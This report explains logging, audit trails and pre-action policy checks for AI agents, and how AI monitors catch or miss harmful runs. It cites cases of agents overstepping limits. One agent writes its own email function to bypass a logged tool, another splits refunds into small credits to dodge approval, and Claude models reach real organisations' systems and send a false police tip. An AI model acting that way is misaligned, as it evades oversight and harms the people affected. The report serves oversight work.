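# Runtime logging and audit trails for deployed AI systems, and their use in preventing harm

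## Logs, audit trails and AI agents

Runtime logging means recording what a computer system does while people are using it. Operators of ordinary software read these records to find faults, trace intrusions and establish who did what. AI systems now produce them in large volumes, and the records matter more than they used to because many of these systems take actions as well as answer questions. They search company databases, send messages and issue payments, often with nobody watching each step. Wang, Sun and colleagues' 2026 survey of 90 studies, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT), cites a Deloitte report from the same year. In that report, 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of such systems within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

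### The terms

A *log* is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes as it runs. People who study AI systems use the word broadly. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record generated by using an AI system. Such records include the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the model's replies, its written reasoning where available, the output of outside software, and details such as times and error codes.

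An *audit trail* is a log with enough structure and protection that someone other than its author can reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. A developer hunting for a bug can tolerate gaps in a log because they know the system well enough to guess what is missing, but an outside investigator can't. Even a log that records every event may be a poor audit trail if the company's own engineers can edit it.

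An *AI agent* is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. The model only produces text. A surrounding program reads that text, runs any action it specifies, and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. Each use of outside software in this loop, such as querying a database or sending an email, is a *tool call*. The *execution path* is the sequence of steps the agent has taken on one task, with the inputs and outputs of each. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, also count calls to the language model and handovers to other agents as steps.

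An agent usually involves two organisations, a *provider* that builds or supplies the AI system and a *deployer* that puts it to use. If a shop runs its customer service on a model rented from an AI company, the AI company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. The record of what the agent did is often split between them. The provider's servers handle the text going into and out of the model, while the shop has the database and the mail server.

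### A support agent and its log

Suppose that the shop's agent handles support tickets. A customer writes in, and the agent reads the ticket, queries the account database and sends an email. It might leave the following lines, which are invented but use the sort of fields that real logging software records:

```
09:14:02  run=5512  step=1  tool=read_ticket
          args={ticket: 4471}
          result="Charged twice in November. Please send
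                  my invoices to dana.reyes@postbox"
          status=ok
09:14:06  run=5512  step=2  tool=query_accounts
          args={customer: 20817, fields: [name, invoices]}
          result={1 record}
          status=ok
09:14:11  run=5512  step=3  tool=send_email
          args={to: dana.reyes@postbox, attach: invoices}
          result={accepted}
          status=ok
```

The run number ties the three entries to one task, "args" holds what the agent passed to the tool, and "result" holds what the tool returned. Wang and colleagues point out that logs like this are only half structured. The logging software supplies the fixed fields, but the contents are free text that depends on the task. Before each entry, the language model also processed everything so far and chose the next step. A fuller log would include the text of those model calls. Some tools also record the reasons the model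 gave or the permissions under which it acted, both of which are missing from the three entries above.

### Checking and recording

The distinction between preventing an act and recording it is much older than AI. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a tutorial on protecting information in shared computers, and security textbooks still teach its design principles.

*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every protected object. When a program tries to open a file, a component that the program cannot bypass identifies the user, checks whether that user may open the file, and blocks access if not. Reusing an earlier result saves time but is risky. For example, an employee who loses access at noon could still read the file at one o'clock if the system relied on a permission check from that morning.

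*Compromise recording* means that when checks fail to prevent a breach, the system should at least record it reliably. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, so the next person who opens it will know. This knowledge is useful as long as the owner can still respond. For example, an army that learns its battle plan has leaked can draw up another. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the idea carried over well to computers, where a clever intruder can also erase the traces of the break-in.

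Smith (2012) reviewed the list 37 years later and found that the importance of the two principles had reversed. Compromise recording, under the name of event logging and auditing, had become part of every secure system. Complete mediation had faded because modern networks spread their decisions over firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to evaluate a request properly. Smith relied on textbooks, teaching standards and professional experience, and did not count real systems. The trend is still easy to believe, because adding a log to a running network is much simpler than forcing every request through a single checkpoint.

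Some designers want to restore both principles for agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) extends complete mediation beyond accesses to every stage of an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the record, and makes the record a main component of the design instead of a fallback. In the support example, complete mediation would put a check between the agent and the mail server before step 3. Compromise recording would guarantee that the entry for step 3 exists and that nobody could remove it undetected.

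### The flight recorder

The most familiar case of compromise recording is the aircraft "black box", which writers on AI often mention. In the early 1950s the Comet, the world's first jet airliner, suffered a series of crashes that investigators struggled to explain because they had very little data. David Warren of the Aeronautical Research Laboratory in Australia had seen a miniature tape recorder at a trade fair and realised that one could be carried in the cockpit, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*. His team had a demonstration model by 1957. Regulators around the world began to require recorders on large airliners during the 1960s.

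*The Evolution of Flight Data Analysis* (Campbell, 2007) quotes a 1962 magazine report that most people in the UK thought cockpit voice recordings had little or no value. In 1972, a British airliner without a voice recorder crashed at Staines, near London, and the judge who led the inquiry complained that investigators still did not know what the crew had said to each other.

By the 1990s, a good flight recorder could help improve safety quickly. Sweedler, of the US National Transportation Safety Board, described the crash of an ATR-72 at Roselawn, Indiana, which killed 68 people. The plane's recorder had tracked 98 quantities, including the positions of the control surfaces and whether the crew had switched on the de-icing equipment. Eight days after the accident, the board issued urgent recommendations on flying that type of aircraft in icing conditions. The recorded data may well have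 protected passengers on later flights in those conditions.

Airlines then found a use for flight data that did not depend on a crash. Walker's *Redefining the Incidents to Learn From* notes that most airliners fly for 30 or 40 years without anyone needing the crash recorder. From the 1970s some aircraft carried a second device, the quick access recorder, which has no crash protection but is easy to unload. After each flight, software scans the data for events such as fast approaches and heavy landings, and compares their frequency with the previous six months. An airline with more than 200 aircraft finds around 7,000 events a month far enough outside the normal range to need immediate investigation, and passengers would notice almost none of them. Since 1 January 2005 the International Civil Aviation Organization has required operators of large airliners to run such a programme.

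In one of Walker's cases, an airline noticed that too many of its aircraft were touching down far along the runway, which makes them more likely to run off the end. It retrained its crews, and long landings became less common. But pilots also began to abandon more landings at low level, and the airline had to look into that too. Without continued monitoring, it would probably have counted the training as a complete success.

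Walker suggests that probably no other single invention has done as much for aviation safety. That is hard to verify, since engines, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, and Walker does not try to separate their effects. In routine monitoring, analysts read the data after the aircraft has landed, so they can only use it to correct later flights.

People working on robots took up the flight recorder analogy before it was applied to language models. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot should continuously record its sensor readings and internal status, so that investigators could find out how and why it had caused an accident. They also thought the public would not trust robots without such records. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal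 into a draft open standard. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, recommended audit trails on the aviation model as one part of a larger scheme, and wanted them to cover near misses as well as accidents. They cautioned that people still have to investigate, using witness testimony and physical evidence alongside the data. Aviation has trusted agencies that do this, which AI mostly lacked when they wrote.

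By October 2026, the idea had been extended to AI agents with *NovaFabric* (2026), a "black-box recorder" meant to produce sealed records of an agent's runs that an investigator can replay. The records are sealed because, according to its documentation, a log that anyone can edit is not evidence.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an agent's developers can't settle in advance what to record, and the same log entry can mean different things in different runs. The recorder on a Boeing 707 captured altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and the times when the crew used the radio. Engineers chose those five measurements before the aircraft flew, and an altitude reading means the same thing on every flight.

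### Why agents are harder to log

In ordinary software, a programmer decides the order of the steps and so knows where to put the instructions that write the log. When something goes wrong, the low-level record usually leads back to the line of code responsible. In an agent, a language model chooses the steps during the run. The same agent may take a different route each time it does the same task, and Kaptein and colleagues report runs of anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands. This makes gaps in the log hard to spot. If the support agent's log for a ticket has no database query, the query may have gone unrecorded, or the model may not have made one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats telling these two cases apart as an open problem.

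Even a complete list of an agent's actions can leave out the reasons for them. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or the agent may have acted on misleading text that an attacker planted in a document it retrieved. The deletion looks identical in the system log either way. The cause lies in the model's input, which may date from much earlier, since many agents keep a memory between sessions.

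Agents also have more places to record from, because each consists of one or more models plus the filters and connecting code around them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends a separate activity log for each component, so that investigators can work out which one contributed to an incident. An agent that can write and run code may also act outside the components its developers gave it. Kaptein and colleagues describe one that bypasses the official email tool by writing its own function for sending email. Logging attached to the official tool would not record that email, but recording at the network boundary would be more likely to catch it. Kaptein and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that most agents in companies could not use code this freely.

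The last difficulty is that no single step may be harmful on its own. Reading a customer's record and sending an email are both routine, but an email sent after reading a confidential record may be a leak. In the three log entries shown earlier, the agent had permission for each tool, and every call ended with "status=ok". If dana.reyes@postbox belongs to the account holder, the shop has given good service, but if it belongs to a stranger who knew the customer's number, the shop has sent that stranger the customer's invoices. A reader needs all three entries to see the danger, and also needs to know whose address it is, which none of them records.

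When several agents work together, the evidence of a breach can be spread across different logs. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a bank that must keep its advisory business separate from its trading business. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then hands a task to a trading agent, whose answer contains information related to the deal. Each agent stays within its permissions, but the exchange between them breaches the required separation, and someone who reads only one agent's log will miss it.

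Nian and colleagues begin with a case much like the support example. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed something it should not have. A good log can then establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible, but the information has already been disclosed. In the shop's log, five seconds passed between the database query and the email. A program able to hold the third step could have stopped the invoices from being sent if it had read the second entry during those five seconds. If it had read the entry the next morning, it could only have helped the shop explain the disclosure. The question for the rest of this discussion is when a record helps to prevent harm and when it only explains it.

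## Checking an action before it runs and reviewing it afterwards

The email in the support example looks routine on its own, so a program can judge it only from what the agent did earlier. Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for programs that do this. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, a company that builds such software.

### A rule that depends on the path

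Suppose an agent has finished some steps and proposes another. Kaptein and colleagues call the path so far P and the proposed step s*, which has a type and an input but no output yet. A is the agent, together with what the organisation has registered about it, such as its owner and purpose. Σ is a shared record of facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have read data from which department.

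A rule, which they call a policy, is a function π of these four things:

```
π(A, P, s*, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1
```

They intend the score as the probability that carrying out s* would break the rule. The function has to be deterministic so that an auditor with the stored inputs can recompute the score and see why a step went ahead. A language model judging another agent may give different verdicts on the same inputs, so they count its judgement as one more step in the path.

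A component called the policy engine evaluates every rule before each step and combines the results:

```
v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)
```

The sign ∏ means "multiply together for all the rules". If π is the probability that the step breaks a rule, 1 − π is the probability that the step follows it. If the rules are independent, the product is the probability that the step follows all of them, and v is the probability that it breaks at least one. Depending on v, the engine lets the step run, pauses it, or blocks it and ends the task. During a pause, the engine can add a warning to the agent's input or ask a person for approval.

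The engine can keep a few running values, such as the number of steps taken and the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, and update them after each step instead of rereading the whole path.

### Instructions, permissions and filters

Companies already control agents in simpler ways, such as writing an instruction like "never email customer data without approval" into the agent's prompt. This makes a leak less likely, but the instruction cannot block the email if the agent proposes it anyway. Under the framework, a prompt is not a rule, because it only changes which steps the agent tends to propose.

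An agent without permission to use email can't send any. But a permission check uses only the agent's identity and the type of step, and ignores the agent's earlier steps. The support agent needs both the account database and the email tool to do its job, so it passes the check at every step. A content filter can find a card number in an email, but it also can't take into account that the agent read a confidential file a minute earlier.

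Rules about the order of steps are also the ones agents break most. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports tests of seven models on such procedures. Every model did worst on rules about the overall sequence and much better at passing the right arguments and making the right number of calls.

Some rules also need the shared record Σ. In the bank example, where the advisory and trading businesses must stay apart, the rule returns 1 if Σ shows that an agent has read data from one side and the proposed step involves the other. Keeping Σ up to date is difficult when many agents work at once. Suppose the shop allows €500 of refunds a day and has paid out €450. If two agents each propose a €40 refund at the same moment, both refunds pass the check because each would fit under the limit on its own, and the total reaches €530. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's engine may miss such violations because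 its copies of Σ take a moment to match. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that protects the relevant part of Σ during the check and commits the change only if the decision still holds.

### The score for the email

Suppose the shop labels its data from 0 to 4 for sensitivity, with invoices at 3, and adopts two of the rules that Kaptein and colleagues suggest. The first applies when a step sends data outside the company, and divides the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched so far by 4, the top of the scale. The second gives a value that rises with the number of completed steps and reaches 1 at a maximum, which the shop sets at ten.

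When the agent proposes the database query, it has completed one step. The query sends nothing outside, so the sensitivity rule gives 0 and the step-count rule gives 0.1. The combined score is 0.1 and the query runs. When the agent proposes the email, it has completed two steps and has read the invoices:

```
sensitivity rule:  3 / 4  = 0.75
step-count rule:   2 / 10 = 0.2
v = 1 − (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.2)
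  = 1 − 0.25 × 0.8
  = 0.8
```

If the shop requires approval for scores above 0.5, the engine holds the email. If the agent had read nothing sensitive, the same email would have scored 0.2 and gone out.

The score is 0.8 whether dana.reyes@postbox belongs to the account holder or to a stranger, because neither rule checks the address. The shop could add a rule that compares the recipient with the address on file, but the engine would then need access to the customer's record. Without that comparison, the engine would hold every email that contains invoices, and most of those would be harmless.

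Individual scores feed into a *risk budget*, B. Kaptein and colleagues want an organisation to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of tasks that end in a violation at or below B. Useful work is part of the goal because an engine that blocked everything would have no violations but be worthless. With a budget of 0.1, the organisation accepts an average of 0.1 violating tasks completing at any moment. A single task that finishes with a score of 0.8 would use eight times that budget.

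The budget counts only the score at a task's last step, so it can miss a riskier step earlier in the task. If someone approves the email and the agent then closes the ticket, the sensitivity rule returns to 0, because closing a ticket sends nothing outside. The step-count rule gives 0.3, so the task enters the budget at 0.3 even though one of its steps scored 0.8. Recording the highest score in each task would fix this.

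*Insuring Every Action* (2026) takes a different approach, borrowed from insurance. Before an action with outside effects runs, the system sets a price on it and draws that price from a limited reserve. If the price is more than what remains, the system falls back on a safer action or escalates the decision. This rule covers what happens when the budget runs out, which Kaptein and colleagues leave open. Someone still has to set the prices, though, and doing that well takes data about past losses.

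### Whether 0.8 is a probability

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the event happens, so about 80% of steps that score 0.8 should turn out to be violations. The shop's score isn't based on how often violations happen. The 0.75 came from the position of invoices on a scale that someone at the shop made up. If the scale had gone up to 5, with invoices still at 3, the sensitivity rule would have given 0.6 and the combined score would have been 0.68 for the same email.

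Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's scores indicate how serious a concern is, and that nobody has checked them against actual violation rates. They call this the central open problem, and solving it would take a large number of paths that people have labelled as violations or not. Until then, the risk budget is not really a count of expected violations. If only one in 1,000 emails that score 0.8 is a leak, an organization that enforces its budget strictly will stop a lot of legitimate work.

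Calibration is possible on a small scale. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a model that scores an agent's plan on nine features, including its length, its estimated cost and whether any step is irreversible. The raw scores poorly matched the observed rates of unsafe plans. Fitting a correction curve to labelled examples cut the average error by a factor of about 6.5. But the whole set had only 428 examples, all synthetic, so it is hard to know whether the correction would work in a real deployment.

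Another problem is that multiplying the scores is only right if the rules are independent, and often they won't be. A long run gives an agent more chances to read sensitive data, so the shop's two scores will tend to rise together. This makes little difference here, because the probability of breaking at least one rule lies between the larger score, 0.75, and the sum, 0.95, however the two rules are related. The error can be much larger with many rules. Twenty rules that each score 0.05 combine to 0.64, but if all twenty respond to the same underlying fact, the true figure could be as low as 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues list this among their open problems, since a large set of rules might block a step that no single rule would.

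Most practical rules avoid the difficulty because they return only 0 or 1, depending on whether, for example, a person approved the email. For such rules, the formula gives 1 if any rule is broken, whether or not the rules are independent. I therefore expect the yes-or-no rules to be the dependable part of the framework for now, and the graded scores to be useful mainly for choosing which steps to examine more closely.

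To calibrate the scores it uses to check actions before they run, an organisation also has to review many finished runs. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes a method that gives a whole run one score and sets the threshold for accepting it. The method accounts for how a bad search result can lead to a bad tool call and then a bad answer, but it needs a sample of past runs that auditors have labelled.

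### Voluntary and enforced checks

Even a good rule is unreliable if the agent can skip it. Kaptein and colleagues call a check *voluntary* when the agent itself contacts the policy engine and could fail to do so. A check is *enforced* when the engine sits between the agent and its tools, so every step must pass through it. They count only enforced checks as a guarantee. Safeguards that a developer builds into the agent's own code don't provide this guarantee, because they run under the agent's authority and nobody can update or audit them separately.

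Agents call Kyvvu's engine before each step, through connections to common agent-building software. The check counts as enforced only if that software makes the call every time, whatever the language model writes.

Even an enforced check covers only the actions that pass through it. Kaptein and colleagues assume that the organisation has set up the agent's environment so that every action does. For high-risk uses, they recommend restricting the agent's ability to run code.

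If the engine that checks actions fails, the organisation must either stop all its agents or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues accept only stopping them where the law requires the guarantee that checking provides. An organisation that handles routine tickets might reasonably let its agents continue with steps that only read public information.

Some organisations rent the whole agent from a supplier that shows them its logs but gives them no way to interrupt it, so they can only review its actions afterwards. An article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues that most companies are in a similar position even with their own systems, because they can log what happened and score the risk but have nothing connecting the score to the running process. The article cites no survey to support "most", but the claim fits an older pattern in which logging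 spread and complete mediation declined.

The shop may be able to work around its supplier because it owns the mail server. Kaptein and colleagues note that a check can sit at the tool as well as inside the agent, so a check at the mail server could hold the email. To apply the sensitivity rule, that check would also need information about the database query, so the shop would have to link the records of its two systems.

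### When a later review is still in time

Kaptein and colleagues rank checking an action before it runs strictly above reviewing it afterwards, because an engine that checks steps beforehand can prevent a violation and also leaves a record, whereas one that reads logs afterwards can only flag a violation that has already happened.

A check before an action runs and a review afterwards can apply the same rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a test of one deterministic check on 1,134 recorded runs containing 2,975 tool calls. The check gave the same verdict on every call whether it ran on the finished record or in a simulation of live use, as one would expect from a deterministic function with the same inputs. The two modes differed only in when the check ran.

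Timing can be written as a condition. A record helps to prevent a harm when

```
capture + detection + decision + action < time to harm
```

Capture is the time an event takes to reach whoever or whatever reads the log. Detection is the time it takes to recognise a problem, decision is the time it takes to choose a response, and action is the time that response takes to work. The time to harm runs from the first recorded sign until nobody can prevent the harm.

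In the support example, five seconds pass between the database query and the email. If the logging software uploads its entries once a minute, capture alone takes too long. If entries arrive within a second and a program needs two more seconds to recognise the risk and one to disable the email tool, the shop can block the email with a second to spare, but a human reviewer would almost certainly be too slow.

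Interception lengthens the time to harm, on the right-hand side of the condition, because the email can't leave until the check has finished. The check may still give the wrong answer, but it can't come too late. Interception also delays every harmless email the shop sends.

Some harms build slowly. A lender's agent might write to a borrower every few days about a debt. Each message is polite and within the rules, so each would pass a check, but by the fiftieth they amount to harassment. Someone who reads the whole correspondence at that point can't undo the harassment but can still prevent the next message. Because the harm takes weeks or months to develop, a weekly review is easily soon enough. The same is true of a chatbot conversation that deteriorates over months.

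For any one step, interception ranks above later review if both apply the same rule to the same information. This ranking doesn't hold for a whole course of conduct, because a later reviewer often has more information. Interception happens before the step has produced any output. A query that should return one record might return 40,000, and nobody can know until it has run. Kaptein and colleagues accept that fixed checks on single steps can miss an agent whose behaviour drifts gradually, and they suggest comparing scores across many finished runs to detect the drift.

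*SARC* (2026) proposes enforcing hard rules at a gate before the action and soft ones in a review afterwards, with a separate route for passing cases to a person. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, makes a similar division and adds that checks after the event help developers find and repair the faulty step. The choice probably depends on whether the organisation could correct the action later. The shop could leave a wrong entry in its own database for a nightly review, but it would need to check an email to a stranger before sending it.

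### How well monitors judge the moment

The timing condition can also be measured in steps instead of seconds. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each harmful run: the step at which the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which stopping would still prevent the harm. The last two can be different steps. For example, an agent might break a rule by copying confidential records into a draft, but do harm only when it sends the draft.

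They then tested monitors that judge each proposed action before it runs, on five benchmarks with 4,033 runs in total.

| Monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| StepSafe (larger version) | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.6% | 51.3% |

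ShieldAgent and AgentDoG miss very few harmful runs, but only because they flag most runs. Qwen3Guard, which classifies whether text is harmful, misses three quarters of the harmful runs, probably because the individual steps look harmless as text. The general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic best balance catching harmful runs with not flagging harmless ones, but they still miss about a fifth of the harmful runs.

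Earlier in the year, *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) used 9,429 runs by coding agents to measure how soon each monitor raised an alert after an agent went wrong. It concluded that no method combined high detection, few false alarms and good timing. The newer figures are better than that conclusion might suggest, but they don't overturn it.

Because harmful runs are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. If the shop's agent handles 10,000 tickets a week and ten are harmful, a monitor with the error rates of GPT-5.6 Sol would stop about eight of the ten. It would also flag about 1,750 harmless tickets, so only one flag in 200 or so would be real. At two minutes each, the flags would take nearly 59 hours a week to review. The shop's false alarm rate might well be lower than on the benchmarks, where many harmless runs closely resemble harmful ones, but it would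 have to be far lower to make the workload manageable.

Moving the threshold only trades false alarms, which erode users' trust, against missed detections, which let harm through (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). The paper also points out that a monitor built from a language model has the same weaknesses as the agent it watches, while fixed rules are more predictable but cover few new kinds of failure.

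*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a monitor can be chosen by how well it explains past incidents. Canale and Soulis simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and sent emails, and collected 62 runs in which the agent reliably failed. In one test, a model read the whole failed run and proposed a single corrected action. In the other, it monitored the run as it unfolded, saw each irreversible action before it happened, and could replace one of them. It was not told whether the run would fail, and 25 successful runs were mixed in. Canale and Soulis then restored the simulated shop to the chosen moment, put in the correction, and let the original agent continue. The score was the improvement in the agent's success rate over repeating its original action.

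GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it had to act live. It tended to step in early and make the agent look something up, but the agent could then still make the same mistake. For the other three models that took both tests, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This is thin evidence for a general rule, but it is reason enough for a company to test its monitor live before relying on it. The agents in these tests were making honest mistakes, and an agent misled by an attacker might be harder to correct.

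### Seven points and six responses

So far the check has come just before the tool call and has mostly allowed or refused it. A flat refusal can itself do harm. In the *AgentLTL* tests, ending the run after a violation was the worst setting for four of the seven models because it left them no chance to recover. Blocking the step and telling the agent why improved compliance for five of the seven, though accuracy rose by only about two percentage points on average.

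Tallam's architecture offers more options, with seven points in an agent's loop where a check can intervene. The examples below come from different steps of the support run.

| Point | What happens there | What a check could do for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Plan formation | The agent settles on a series of steps | Reject a plan to read invoices and send them outside |
| Context retrieval | The agent fetches material to reason over | Limit the search to this customer's records |
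| Tool selection | The agent chooses a tool | Withhold the email tool for this ticket |
| Argument generation | The agent fills in the details | Replace the recipient with the address on file |
| Action commit | The call leaves the system | Hold the email |
| Output return | The tool's result comes back | Notice that a query returned too many records |
| Audit emission | The system seals the record | Confirm that the record is complete |

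The action commit is the last point at which a step can be stopped with nothing to undo. Checking earlier is usually better, since a check on the plan can catch the combination of reading and sending before either has happened. But Tallam reports that few agent systems output their plans in a form that can be checked. Nearly all of them allow a check at the tool call, so most existing products intervene there.

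A check's position also limits what it can control, and information from earlier checks helps later ones. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) found this in a simpler system that answers single questions from a set of documents. When they withheld the documents from the final check on the answer, the check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

At each point, the architecture offers six responses besides allowing or denying the step:

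- *Pause* suspends the agent until some condition is settled.
- *Escalate* passes the decision to a person or to another system with more authority.
- *Narrow* lets the agent continue with fewer permissions, for example without external email for the rest of the session.
- *Modify* rewrites the step, as when the engine swaps in the address on file.
- *Defer* holds the step until a condition is met, and reconsiders if a deadline passes first.
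- *Rollback* returns the agent to an earlier state and tries to reverse what it has done since.

Rollback is the most demanding, because some actions can't be undone. The shop can cancel a refund that hasn't cleared, but it can't unsend an email. Tallam proposes that organisations sort actions in advance by whether they can be reversed, and require explicit authorisation for those that can't. That is sensible but, as she admits, it leaves whoever writes the rules to decide which actions can be reversed.

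Her support-agent case shows how much the wording of those rules matters. A company requires approval for refunds above a certain amount, and the agent avoids the requirement by issuing several small credits or another benefit worth the same money. She proposes attaching the approval requirement to the ability to pay out value, whichever tool the agent uses. This covers a change of tool, but to catch a series of small credits, the engine must either send every one for approval or keep a running total. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps totals. It blocks outright violations, and when an agent crosses a softer limit, it holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises that limit by half to avoid repeatedly interrupting the agent at the same level of activity, so an agent that persists gets more room each time.

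### Delay and the people who decide

Checking every step can add too little delay to notice, though the usual objection is that it slows the agent down. Tallam built the core of her engine and timed it with 32 rule clauses. Decisions took between 5 and 15 microseconds on average, and 99% took less than 20. An agent's step typically takes from a tenth of a second to several seconds.

These figures cover the rule evaluation alone. Tallam simulated the agent and the surrounding systems, and she says this is not an evaluation of a full system. She estimates that issuing a temporary credential takes tens of milliseconds and that classifying individual records can take seconds. The core behaved as designed in replays of some of her attack cases. When an agent read confidential material and then tried to send a message outside, the engine narrowed the agent's permissions. These replays are evidence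 that the logic works, but not that it would stop an attacker in a real company.

Checks that need judgement take much longer. The two best live supervisors in the tests by Canale and Soulis also reasoned the most, writing about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) at each decision. The weakest, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote about 1,000. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a way to keep most of the speed. Fixed rules run first and settle the clear cases, a second stage traces where the data came from, and only unresolved cases go to slower checks of meaning. In the shop, a reply that contains no customer data would pass at once, while the email with the invoices would wait for further checks.

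When a check ends in a request for human approval, the delay depends on how quickly someone responds. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a fleet of agents can generate more requests than anyone can meaningfully review. Tallam warns that reviewers who get too many requests with too little context will approve them without thinking. To reduce the load, an organisation can log a new rule's verdicts for a while before letting it block anything, to see how many requests it would create.

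The same strain affects reviews after the event. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers measure how long their staff take to review and fix a problem once an AI monitor has correctly flagged it. If a surge of agent activity produces a surge of flags, that time can grow until the response comes too late, even though every flag was right. In the timing condition, capture and detection stay short while the decision takes longer. Companies could shorten the queue by letting AI agents resolve some flags. The paper also proposes that they report those cases separately, with their share of all flags and the time each took to fix.

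## Recorded warnings that did not lead to action

A correct flag may prevent nothing because the queue is slow, a reviewer decides against a response, or the company has no reviewer at all. Six things have to go right between an event and the prevention of harm, and the shop with the support agent could fail at any of them.

| Link | What has to happen | How it could fail in the shop |
|---|---|---|
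| Capture | The system records the event | The agent sends the email through code that the log doesn't cover |
| Flag | A detector or a person marks the record as possibly harmful | The monitor sees three permitted calls and marks none |
| Review | Someone with authority examines the flag | The flag waits in a queue all weekend |
| Decision | The reviewer chooses a response | The reviewer takes the stranger's address for the customer's |
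| Action | The response takes effect | The shop disables the email tool after the email has gone |
| Follow-up | Someone checks that the danger has passed and tells those affected | The stranger opens a new ticket with another customer's number |

If each of the six links works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Improving the flag from 90% to 99% raises this only to 58%. If any link never works, the chain never works, so a detector's accuracy is a poor measure of how much harm a company prevents.

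### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page described no suspect, and the model left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic was running a test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. Based on the transcript, Anthropic judged that the model was producing sample text and was not trying to deceive anyone.

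Anthropic had a transcript of Claude submitting a false tip on a Philadelphia police website. The website also recorded the tip, but its filter marked it as spam and never forwarded it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, and they then found it in the website's records. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and notified the police nine days later. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

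Most of the delay therefore came before anyone at Anthropic had flagged the tip. One likely reason is that the model had broken none of its instructions. Anthropic had barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive. But the company acknowledged, in a passage quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, that it had not forbidden the model to fill in and send forms. A monitor that compared the model's actions with its instructions would have found nothing wrong.

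Volume probably mattered too. Anthropic had been searching its transcripts since the summer, but for more serious incidents. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search. An AI agent first went through about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that staff came across in August while collecting files for the outside evaluator METR. One of the missed transcripts contained a fourth break-in, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. People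 would have needed about 150 working years to review them at two minutes each.

The wider search found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. The fake tip, a few lines typed into a public form, would hardly have counted. Anthropic found it 19 days after publishing the search results, in what AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes as an internal review. The record was complete from the first night, but nobody had yet searched it for this kind of incident.

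By then the company also had a check that could stop an action before it happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the program flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The program was built in response to a different kind of incident, and it would probably have let the Philadelphia form through because that test required the model to be online.

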